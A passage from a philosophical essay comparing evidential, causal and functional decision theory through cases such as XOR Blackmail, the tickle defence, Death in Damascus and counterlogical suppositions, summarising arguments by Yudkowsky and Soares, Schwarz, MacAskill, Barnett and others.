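She has just read the letter, which explains all this. If she pays, she can be certain that there are no termites, so by the evidential formula paying is worth −$1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that there are termites, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore pays. Under CDT, her credence t that there are termites is the same for both options. Paying is worth −1,000,000t − 1,000 and refusing is worth −1,000,000t, so an agent who follows CDT refuses.

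One can see what the payment buys by comparing a person who always pays with one who always refuses, when each has a prior chance p of having termites.

| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; pays $1,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) |
| Refuser | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | 1,000,000p |

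The payer's expected cost is higher by $1,000(1 − p). If one house in ten has termites, she loses $100,900 on average and the refuser loses $100,000. Their houses have termites equally often, and being a payer only ensures that the letter comes when the house is sound.

Joyce objected to comparing one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers' because the two groups had not been offered the same thing. That objection does not apply here, since payers and refusers start with the same chance of termites. Even an agent who follows EDT would agree with the comparison before the letter could arrive. At that point, whether she is a payer is no evidence about her house, so she would spend up to 1,000(1 − p) to bind herself to refuse, but she pays once she has the letter.

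Barnett considers how a defender of EDT might answer. The letter has come and the psychologist is infallible, so if the homeowner refuses to pay, she has termites. A one-boxer lets the psychologist's prediction vary with her choice, although the prediction is in the past and her choice does not cause it. The defender can then ask why she should not treat the termites the same way. This is a fair question for anyone who wants to one-box and refuse to pay. A two-boxer can ignore it, since she holds both the prediction and the termites fixed. Barnett replies using his own amendment, under which an agent considers the effects of being the kind of agent who would pay, and these include the prediction but not the termites.

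Sometimes the agent's expectations about herself are enough to produce a harmful correlation. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent may take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and reverse her choice, and she would then need a medical check that costs $1,000. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, in which case she would be $900 worse off overall. So if she follows EDT, she takes the $1, as she expected. EDT gives someone who starts with that belief no reason to act differently, even if no sensible person would start with it.

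### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a careful agent who follows EDT would smoke. He held that the lesion can affect a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she notices a craving for cigarettes, she already has evidence of the lesion before she decides whether to smoke. Among people with the same craving and beliefs, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain. Her decision therefore gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and she may as well smoke for the pleasure of it.

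Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in symbols. Let C be the common cause and let T be a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If C influences her act a only through T, then

Cr(a | T & C) = Cr(a | T & not-C), and therefore Cr(C | a & T) = Cr(C | T).

If an agent knows T, her act gives her no further evidence about C, and therefore none about anything connected with the act only through C. T is a "metatickle", a sign that any sufficiently self-aware agent should be able to find. The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box.

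The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the psychologist predicts the agent's choice from her beliefs and desires, and she knows them as well as he does, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and the evidential formula favours taking the extra thousand. Eells welcomed this result, since he wanted EDT to agree with CDT. But anyone who was attracted to EDT because it recommends one-boxing loses that reason for holding it. Such a person could reply that an agent can notice her own craving for cigarettes, while a psychologist may know things about how she decides that she cannot discover, so she should smoke and one-box. This position is coherent, but it makes EDT's verdicts depend on how well the agent knows herself.

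Her self-knowledge would also have to be very good. One-boxing remains the better news as long as

1,000,000 × [Cr(million | one-boxing) − Cr(million | two-boxing)] > 1,000,

that is, as long as the two conditional probabilities differ by more than 0.001. A metatickle that removed 99 per cent of the original difference of 0.98 would leave 0.0098, which is still almost ten times too much. Since the stakes are the same in the smoking lesion, the craving would have to be just as informative there.

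Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get the agent to this point. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes his model, in which she grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the better news value. As she becomes certain of either choice, the difference between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to nothing. If she starts out undecided, she leans towards one box, and the difference falls as she grows surer, until the two options look equally good. She stops there, almost certain that she will one-box. If she starts out nearly certain that she will two-box, she ends up certain of it.

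Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop deliberating when two options look equally good if she could still learn something about the box from her act. In his own model, the difference between the conditional probabilities keeps shrinking even then, and every starting point leads to two-boxing. He allows an exception for an agent who believes the psychologist has access to some hidden part of how she decides. Such an agent does not see her choice as the product of her own beliefs, desires and decision rule, and he thinks she is not fully effective as an agent. Lewis had earlier granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but objected that a decision theory should also advise people who lack it. Huttegger answers that less than ideal agents may also find it too hard to weigh all the causal hypotheses that CDT requires them to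 consider.

One can also define the problem so that the defence does not apply. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts a case as Newcomb's problem only if nothing the participant knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, alters her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. The dispute with Eells is then about whether a rational person could ever be in such a case.

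Self-knowledge does not help the homeowner in XOR Blackmail, because the rule for sending the letter connects her act with the termites. Once she has the letter, paying and having termites exclude each other, whatever she learns about her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she pays even if she knows her beliefs and desires perfectly. They think philosophers should drop the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT, partly because it requires an agent who does not know what she wants. They also point out that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. XOR Blackmail has neither of these flaws, and it seems the stronger objection.

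### Ahmed's defence

Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT, does not try to make it agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem. Khan, citing Ahmed, attributes to evidentialists the view that an agent can accept that her act has no causal influence on the state of the world and still deny that causal influence matters for practical rationality. Someone who holds this view regards "managing the news" as just an unflattering description of choosing by evidence. The drawback is that she must also accept abstaining in the smoking lesion unless the tickle defence works, and must pay in XOR Blackmail either way.

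Ahmed also thinks that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem, even with a predictor who is only 90 per cent accurate. If he is right, and the tickle defence handles ordinary medical cases, EDT and CDT will seldom disagree in practice. Neal disputes Ahmed's claim, arguing that a predictor with existing technology could use ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose to predict well enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. He thinks that people who picture such a set-up in detail will see that they should take both boxes.

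### Revising beliefs during deliberation

The more cautious amendment starts from problems in which CDT seems to make too little use of the evidence. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing if Paul relies on his initial credence that he is probably not a psychopath. *Egan and Agents* reports that in its author's informal polls, most philosophers with no training in decision theory thought he should not press. Paul's inclination to press is evidence that he is a psychopath, and therefore that pressing would cause his death.

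Jeffrey had proposed a test that takes account of such evidence. He meant it as a refinement of EDT, but one can state it with CDT's interventions. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to the agent once she supposes that she has decided on it. Let D_a be the proposition that she has decided on a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Σₒ Cr(o | do(a), D_a) · U(o) ≥ Σₒ Cr(o | do(b), D_a) · U(o).

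Causal-evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose an act that still looks best after she has decided on it. She first learns what her decision reveals about the world, then compares her options by their effects in the world as she now believes it to be.

More than one act can pass the test. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent to take. Each box looks best once she has decided on it, so the test does not determine which to take. In other problems, no act passes.

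### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper made one of these famous, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives a version with dollar values. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death wrote in his appointment book the city where he expected to find her, and he has to go there. He predicts perfectly. She will die if they are in the same city, and she values her life at $1,000.

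| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flees | $999 | −$1 |

Her decision does not cause Death's, so under CDT she holds his destination fixed. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that she will stay. She is then 90 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus, and the options are worth

EU(staying) = 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

EU(fleeing) = 0.9 × 999 + 0.1 × (−1) = 899.

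Fleeing looks far better. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death wrote "Aleppo", and staying starts to look better. Neither act is ratifiable. Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was the right result, since any reason to expect her to go to one city is a reason to prefer the other.

Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, both building on Skyrms's model of deliberation, say more about where she should end up. In Joyce's account she should not act on her first calculation, because its result is itself evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death will be. She should become somewhat more confident that she will choose the option that looks better, revise her credence about Death to match, and calculate again. She stops when a further calculation would change nothing. If s is her credence that she will stay, the options are equally good when

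1,000(1 − s) = 999s − (1 − s), which gives s = 0.5005.

At that point both options are worth $499.50, and she has used all the evidence her deliberation can give her. Joyce thinks she may then choose either. Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe about her choice, not which act is rational.

Under EDT she stays, because she expects to die wherever she goes and staying saves her a dollar. Khan shows that Huttegger's reconciliation of the two theories does not carry over to this problem without further assumptions. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation leads to two-boxing no matter how self-knowledge weakens the correlation, but in Death in Damascus the result depends on how it does so.

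In other unstable problems the agent's final beliefs are less evenly balanced. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, which Soares and Levinstein also discuss, a woman is aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot and always miss. Of people without it, 10 per cent shoot and always hit. Her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT recommends it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if she were certain that she would shoot, shooting would be worth about −16.7. If she were certain that she would hold fire, her credence in the lesion would fall to about 0.05 and shooting would be worth about 7.9.

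If those proportions stay fixed while she deliberates, she settles at about 32 per cent confidence that she will shoot, where her credence in the lesion is 0.25 and both options are worth 0. Her leaning towards shooting has lowered the value of shooting from 2 to 0, compared with −16.7 under EDT.

### The price of a random coin

Ahmed devised a variant of Death in Damascus that counts against this treatment. Fleeing is now free, and a man offers the woman a coin for $1. The toss is truly random, so Death cannot foresee the result. She has an even chance of surviving if she buys the coin and lets it decide where she goes, but Death will certainly find her if she does not buy it. Under EDT, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499, and going to either city without it is worth $0, so she buys it.

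Under CDT, her credences that Death is going to Damascus or to Aleppo add up to 1, and she uses the same credences for every option. So at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more to her, while the coin is worth $499. She therefore doesn't buy the coin, and she dies. She would make the same choice using either the credences she began with or those she has when she finishes deliberating. A similar calculation led the buyer in the last section to pay for a box that was probably empty. Both agents know that they will be predicted correctly but ignore this when they value their options. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin, although they allow that some other version of the theory might recommend buying it.

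### Why deliberation does not lead to one-boxing

Joyce's procedure can change what an agent does in Death in Damascus or Murder Lesion because the better option there depends on her credences. It does not change what she does in Newcomb's problem because, as Huttegger notes, one-boxing is the worse choice there whatever her credences are. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of q, her credence that the million is in the box.

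Suppose she begins 90 per cent confident that she will one-box, so that q is 0.892 and two-boxing is worth $893,000. She sees that two-boxing is better by $1,000 and becomes more confident that she will two-box, which lowers q. Two-boxing is still better by $1,000, so her confidence keeps rising until she is certain. By then q is 0.01, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Deliberation has lowered her expected payoff by $882,000 without giving her any reason to go back to one-boxing.

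The ratifiability test has the same result, since two-boxing is the only act that passes it. If she supposes that she has decided to one-box, q is 0.99, and taking both boxes would be worth $991,000, while taking one would be worth $990,000. If she supposes that she has decided to two-box, the values are $11,000 and $10,000.

Soares and Levinstein add a third option to Death's visit, which raises the same difficulty. Staying and fleeing are both free, and the woman can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying in either city is worth $0 to her, and surviving in either is worth $1,000. After the cost of the trip, dying on the mountain is worth $500, because she gets to talk with the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1. Whatever she believes about where Death is going, at least one of the cities has a higher expected value than the mountain, so under CDT she never climbs, however long she deliberates,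 and she dies with nothing. Under EDT she climbs and gets the $500. She will climb only if her decision theory allows Death's destination to vary with her choice.

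## Adding logical dependence

The woman whom Death is pursuing does climb Mount Olympus if she follows *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both CDT and EDT. She regards her choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and desires and returns an act. Death predicts her act by working out what the same function returns, so he would be waiting at whichever place it returned, including the mountain. She therefore expects nothing from going to either city and $500 from the climb.

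EDT gives the same verdict, but FDT's calculation is much closer to CDT's. As in CDT, the agent draws a graph, intervenes on one node, and holds fixed everything that does not descend from it. In FDT, however, the graph represents logical facts as well as physical events, and the node she intervenes on represents a logical fact.

### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer what is on the other, although neither calculator influences the other. Both displays depend on what the sum is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviours of two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on that function. The agreement doesn't require a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but if aliens had discovered arithmetic for themselves, their calculators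 would agree with ours too.

Causal dependence is a special case of this relation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on both the calculator and the sum. Correlation alone does not establish dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green. Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast to separate predictors from lesions. They think a psychologist with an accurate model of the agent is like a second calculator working out the same sum, whereas a lesion that causes cancer does not evaluate anyone's decisions.

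They give no strict definition, so Barnett supplies one. On his reading, B subjunctively depends on A in any of these cases:

- A and B are physical events, and B causally depends on A;
- A states what the agent's decision function returns for a given input, and B follows logically from A;
- A states what the function returns, and B describes the agent's act.

### Intervening on the function

Write F for the output of FDT when it runs on the agent's credences Cr and her graph G. The graph has a node for F, with an arrow to ACT and further arrows to every copy or prediction that computes the same function. In Barnett's simplified version, the expected utility of an act is

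EU_FDT(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(F = a)) · U(o).

This is CDT's formula with F in place of ACT. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for it is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The graph contains a node whose name mentions the graph, which may look circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent can have a node for F without yet knowing its value, and that a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself.

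In the twin prisoner's dilemma, F has one arrow to the agent's act and another to her twin's. If she sets F to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. No value of F leads to only one of them defecting, so those outcomes have probability 0. She therefore cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the second arrow goes to the prediction. If the psychologist is right 99 times in 100, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT.

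She knows that she follows FDT and that FDT recommends one-boxing, so she is 99 per cent sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to change her mind at the last moment and take the other thousand as well. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that F is "two-box", and on that supposition the psychologist probably foresaw it and left the box empty. Her confidence about what she will do does not enter the comparison. For the same reason, she takes the $100 in the cosmic-ray case, even if she had expected to take the $1.

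XOR Blackmail is the case in which FDT and EDT disagree. The function's output for the input "letter" has arrows to the homeowner's act and to the psychologist's prediction. The prediction and the termites both influence whether he sends the letter, but no arrow leads from the function to the termites. The probability of termites is therefore the same whatever the function returns, so the homeowner compares the expected costs of always paying and always refusing, and refusing is cheaper. An agent who follows EDT abandons this comparison once the letter comes, but one who follows FDT still uses it and refuses.

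The new node also restricts which graphs an agent may draw. A lesion can change what somebody does, but it cannot change the value of a mathematical function, so no arrow may run from a lesion to F. Soares and Levinstein therefore have to add details to Joyce's Murder Lesion about how the lesion affects the choice. In one version, every agent has one of two built-in programs, and the lesion affects which one. With probability y the program acts on its own, and otherwise it does what FDT recommends. Given the agent's initial credence that she has the lesion, shooting the despot is worth 2, so it adds 2(1 − y) to the expected payoff and FDT recommends it. She keeps that credence because she disregards the cases in which FDT does not control what she does. Soares and Levinstein admit that people who shoot may still do worse on average than those who don't, but they attribute this to those cases.

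### How much of causal decision theory remains

FDT keeps expected utility, the graph, the do( ) operation, and the rule that an agent must hold fixed whatever does not depend on the thing she varies. It replaces the dependence relation with a wider one, and the act with the output of a function. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a third, separate change. An agent who follows their full theory treats what she observes as part of the function's input instead of conditioning on it, so the observation determines which node she intervenes on. She also has less need to know which instance of herself she is, since an intervention on F applies to all of them.

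It is less clear whether this preserves the idea that acts are means. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though FDT and CDT disagree only about what would happen if the agent performed a given act. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that if this were the disagreement, FDT would be a form of CDT as Gibbard and Harper conceived it, with unusual views about conditionals that would need a defence. If the opaque box is in fact empty, the natural answer to "What would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. He grants that the question can be read another way when the predictor is very reliable.

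He also points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by situations in which nobody performs it. The value of refusing to pay a blackmailer can come entirely from cases in which no threat arrives. So he recommends describing FDT as a theory about what would be true if *FDT returned* a given act. This description seems more accurate. It treats the function's output as the means, and the agent's own act as only one of the things that depend on that output.

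### Supposing the impossible

A function has exactly one output for each input. If FDT returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, then "FDT returns two-box" is false in the same way that "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is false. Yet the agent has to suppose that it is true to calculate what two-boxing is worth. Unless there is a tie, she makes an impossible supposition like this for every option but one. Philosophers call conditionals that begin with such suppositions *counterlogicals*.

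In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Given both A and not-A, one may infer "A or B" from A, for any B, and then infer B because A is false. Barnett uses this rule to argue against FDT. Suppose an agent must choose between a and b, and a leads to the better outcome, so FDT returns a. To evaluate b, she supposes that F = b. But F = a is a logical truth, so she now has a contradiction, and it follows that b leads to an outcome better than a's. By the second part of Barnett's definition, that outcome depends on F = b. FDT should therefore have returned b.

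Barnett describes his argument as a variant of the "5 and 10" problem, in which a computer program that can read its own source code chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program looks for proofs of how much it gets if it takes each bill, then takes the one with the larger proven payoff. Let S be the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." The program can reason as follows.

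1. Suppose there is a proof of S. When the program finds it, it will take the five.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It will not take the ten. In classical logic, an if-then statement with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, S is true.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can express arithmetic, a system that can prove step 4 can also prove S.

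If the search finds this proof before the obvious one, the program takes the five. Everything it has proved is true, but the second half of S is true only because the program does not take the ten, so that half does not show what the program would have got by taking it.

Both arguments count against an agent who works out the consequences of each output by logical proof, but they do not directly affect the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give. Their agent receives a finished graph, sets F = b, and follows the arrows. If no arrow leads to Barnett's improbably good outcome, the agent does not consider it. A defender of FDT could therefore reject the second part of Barnett's definition, which is his reconstruction and not Yudkowsky and Soares's own.

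A causal decision theorist who adds logical dependence to her graph has to explain how to draw it. Pearl has described how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody can run an experiment in which a function returns something that it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than causal decision theory's, and say that finding a method for drawing these graphs is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory.

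Schwarz raises two further difficulties. An agent who supposes that F = b presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that F is not b. She is then certain of the axioms but denies something that follows from them, so her credences violate the laws of probability. This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, also applies to FDT. The theorem assumes that an agent's credences stay coherent under a supposition.

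The other difficulty is that the supposition has no clear limits. If the agent supposes that FDT returns a different output in one decision problem, may the agent still assume that FDT's outputs in other problems are unchanged? If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

### Replies to the counterlogical problem

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". A mathematician who does not know whether the twin prime conjecture is true can still reason about what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. People can also tell when somebody is predicting them, and think about how the prediction would differ if they chose differently. An FDT agent needs only this limited skill, and perhaps no general theory of impossibility. Barnett concedes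 the point for the sake of argument. Philosophers have no agreed analysis of causation either, but few regard that as a fatal flaw in CDT.

The mathematical example supports FDT less than it seems, because the mathematician does not know that her supposition is impossible. As Schwarz notes, when mathematicians suppose something in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, they draw out its consequences and accept the resulting contradiction. An agent who already knows what FDT recommends is in a similar position when she supposes that it recommends something else. The everyday examples are better, but a defender of CDT can explain them without appealing to impossible suppositions. When people imagine having been more predictable, they may be imagining that their character or habits had been different.

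Logical uncertainty offers another way to get the probabilities. Before an agent finishes her calculation, she may not know what F is, and she could give each possible output a credence between 0 and 1. Barnett mentions work by Garrabrant and colleagues on how to assign such credences. The agent could then use the ordinary conditional probability Cr(o | F = b) without intervening on anything.

This would be an evidential version of FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they lack a definition of conditional probability that works for logical sentences known to be false. It would also work only for agents with limited powers of calculation, since an agent with unlimited powers, like Barnett's idealised agent, is never uncertain about the output of a function. And an agent who was nearly sure that F = a might treat F = b mainly as evidence of a mistake in her reasoning, in which case the cosmic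 ray problem could return.

Some philosophical logicians reply by allowing impossible worlds. On the standard account, "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds where A holds that are most like ours. A logical falsehood holds in no possible world, so every counterlogical, a conditional that begins with a logical falsehood, is trivially true. Philosophers who reject this result can add worlds in which a logical falsehood holds but some other statements don't. Some counterlogicals are then true and others false. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want something like this when they say that elliptic curves would have had different properties if Fermat's last theorem had been false.

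FDT requires the nearest such world to be one in which the function returns b, everything that computes it returns b, and almost everything else stays the same. But in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either mathematics as a whole would be radically different, and the laws of nature with it, or every mathematical statement would be true. He pictures a world without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has any value. So impossible worlds may give counterlogicals some content, but a defender of FDT still has to explain why the world FDT requires is the nearest one.

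Yudkowsky and Soares respond that CDT has the same problem, because it asks the agent to imagine her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. When a defender of CDT considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function also returned "one-box". Schwarz says that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly do not require impossible suppositions, and that even Pearl's plausibly does not. Schwarz seems right. CDT does ask the agent to imagine a reliable predictor making an error, but this is not usually a contradiction, though it may be far-fetched.

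### When two systems compute the same function

Even with a satisfactory theory of counterlogicals, an agent who follows FDT would have to know which things in the world compute her function. MacAskill argues that often there is no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the two calculators compute different functions. If people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function in different notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is correct.

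The same doubt arises if a psychologist simulates the agent, because whether the simulation computes her function depends on how one interprets its outputs. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends one-boxing on some interpretations and two-boxing on others. Most philosophical accounts of when a physical process performs a given computation only require some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are many such mappings. Under one of them, a part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice, even though this change is plainly irrelevant to whether she should take a thousand dollars.

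One could answer that the psychologist's behaviour determines how to interpret his simulation. He pays out the million when the simulation ends in one state and withholds it when it ends in another, so the first state means "one-box" for his purposes. This handles the foreign minus sign but gives no general test for the economy or for a program that is only roughly like the agent. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between functions, since most predictors will have only an approximate model of the agent, but they leave it to later work.

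Replying to MacAskill, the decision theorist Abram Demski, who has defended theories of this family, says that the indeterminacy is a problem for other decision theories too, and that FDT tries to address it directly. He adds that EDT runs into trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. But this does not show that CDT has the problem, at least in the cases discussed here. To apply CDT to Newcomb's problem, the agent only has to know whether her act affects what is in the box, and she can know that without deciding what function anything computes.

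### Predictors who use no copy

A predictor can also be reliable without computing anything like the agent's function. MacAskill suggests that Scottish people might tend to one-box and English people to two-box, so somebody could predict the choice from nationality alone. A predictor might also paint the transparent box green because he knows green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these connections as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most predictors would work in ways like these, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

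Demski suggested to MacAskill that an advocate of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made his forecast. The force of this reply depends on why someone was drawn to FDT. It will disappoint anyone who thinks a reliable forecast is enough to justify one-boxing. But someone who wanted to separate forecasts from lesions already needed a reason to treat some reliable correlations differently from others, and she may group the Scottish case with the lesions.

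An advocate of FDT still has to say which processes count as predictions. MacAskill describes a physical process that makes people inclined to one-box and also puts money in the opaque box. If it does both directly, FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that a second person examines the process, sees that it will make somebody one-box, and puts the money in himself. The advocate will presumably want to one-box, since somebody is now making a prediction. But the agent's situation has hardly changed, and we can construct a series of cases in which the person who fills the box understands less and less of what he is doing. At some point in the series, a tiny change will reverse FDT's recommendation.

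A sharp change in a recommendation is not absurd in itself. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when a predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent, because the expected utilities change gradually and cross at that point. If subjunctive dependence came in degrees, FDT could switch for the same reason, but nobody can say what those degrees are without a theory of similarity.

### Whether followers of FDT do better

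Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that people who follow FDT end up with more of what they want. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Rewarding people for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, or punishing them for following FDT, would be an unfair test. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), nevertheless imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that one can invent such a government for any theory.

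Fairness is harder to define than to illustrate. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game in which an agent loses if she does the same as a copy of someone who follows FDT. The outcome depends on what she does, yet only a follower of FDT is sure to lose. Schwarz adds that a defender of CDT will not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best.

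He also offers a case in which following FDT seems to make a person's life worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he should have children. Someone who followed CDT would have none and live more happily.

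A reader of Schwarz's page objected that the story is inconsistent, since the grandfather and every earlier ancestor would have needed the same reason to have children. The first one without that reason would have had none. Schwarz replied that he meant a less strict version, in which the man is only fairly confident about his father, and that he could not see how followers of FDT do better in that version, even statistically.

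Schwarz's other suggestion is to get the benefits of cooperation by changing what an agent wants. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma valued the other's money as much as her own, she would care about their total. Cooperating would raise that total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the other cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the other defects. Cooperation would then dominate, so CDT would recommend it. This may be good advice for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't help a selfish twin decide what to do, and instrumental rationality takes her ends as given.

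MacAskill thinks the claim about success conflates two questions: which act is right, and which procedure is best for an agent to live by. He would use CDT to answer both. It may be right to defect against one's twin and also right to be the kind of person who cooperates, if other people can recognise that kind of person and treat her better. This generalises Joyce's reply about self-modification, and the agent still defects when she has to choose. Demski answers that his own standard is clear, since he holds that a good theory should recommend the plan with the highest expected value according to the agent's earlier beliefs. A defender of CDT has no reason to accept that standard once those beliefs are out of date.

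The two sides have not moved much closer since 2019. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes a way out. The proposal starts from the common observation that academic decision theorists and advocates of FDT, many of whom write on the website LessWrong, are trying to do different things.

### Imagining a different function

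Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes. Such agents exist, so this supposition is at worst false. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which she goes through a list of other decision functions, imagines having each one, and acts as the best would. They reject it because the psychologist predicted her actual function, the one that goes through the list. To connect the prediction with her choice, she would have to imagine that he treated this function as though it behaved like another, which is again an impossible supposition.

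That objection assumes that she keeps her actual function fixed while she imagines the alternatives, which Barnett thinks she should not do. In the twin dilemma, she knows that whatever function she has, her twin has the same one. She can therefore imagine without contradiction that both have a different function. He thinks this is what people who favour cooperation have always meant.

She then needs some reason to change the function in both heads at once. If the twins have a common origin, or if the psychologist studied her before he made his prediction, an ordinary causal connection may provide that reason, and her graph no longer needs a node for a logical fact. But she has no such connection to a duplicate who evolved independently on the other side of the universe. FDT still recommends cooperating with that duplicate, and a theory that uses only causal arrows would need some other reason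 to recommend it.

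## Changing what counts as an effect of the act

FDT links the agent's choice to the prediction by adding a logical fact to her graph. A one-boxer would not need that fact if the contents of the box were an effect of her act. She could then keep CDT's formula, still intervene on ACT, and change only her view of which arrows lead out of it. The difficulty is finding a reason to draw an arrow that CDT leaves out.

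### Causation from the agent's point of view

Huw Price looks for the reason in the agent's own evidence, starting from David Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that if a person knows a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should normally be 0.5. He made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a reliable crystal ball that shows how the coin will land. Someone with that evidence should follow it and ignore the chance. Ned Hall later suggested dropping the exception. On his view, if the crystal ball is reliable, the chance of heads is not really 0.5, and the case is odd because of its chances.

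Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes the same treatment for causation. He describes Newcomb's problem as a case in which causation is strange, whereas most philosophers describe it as a case in which a choice is evidence for an outcome it doesn't causally influence. He takes it to be part of the nature of causation that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences that EDT uses. If one-boxing is strong evidence of the million for the person deliberating, she should regard the million as depending causally on her choice. Cr(million | do(one-boxing)) is then 0.99 instead of q, and CDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does.

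Price wants this result only for the most "supernatural" versions of the problem. In realistic cases, he thinks CDT's usual advice is right and evidentialists should accept it too. This presumably requires the deliberating agent's evidence to differ from an onlooker's, much as in the tickle defence. A doctor who sees Coco eating chocolate learns something about Coco's migraine that Coco may not learn from deciding to eat it.

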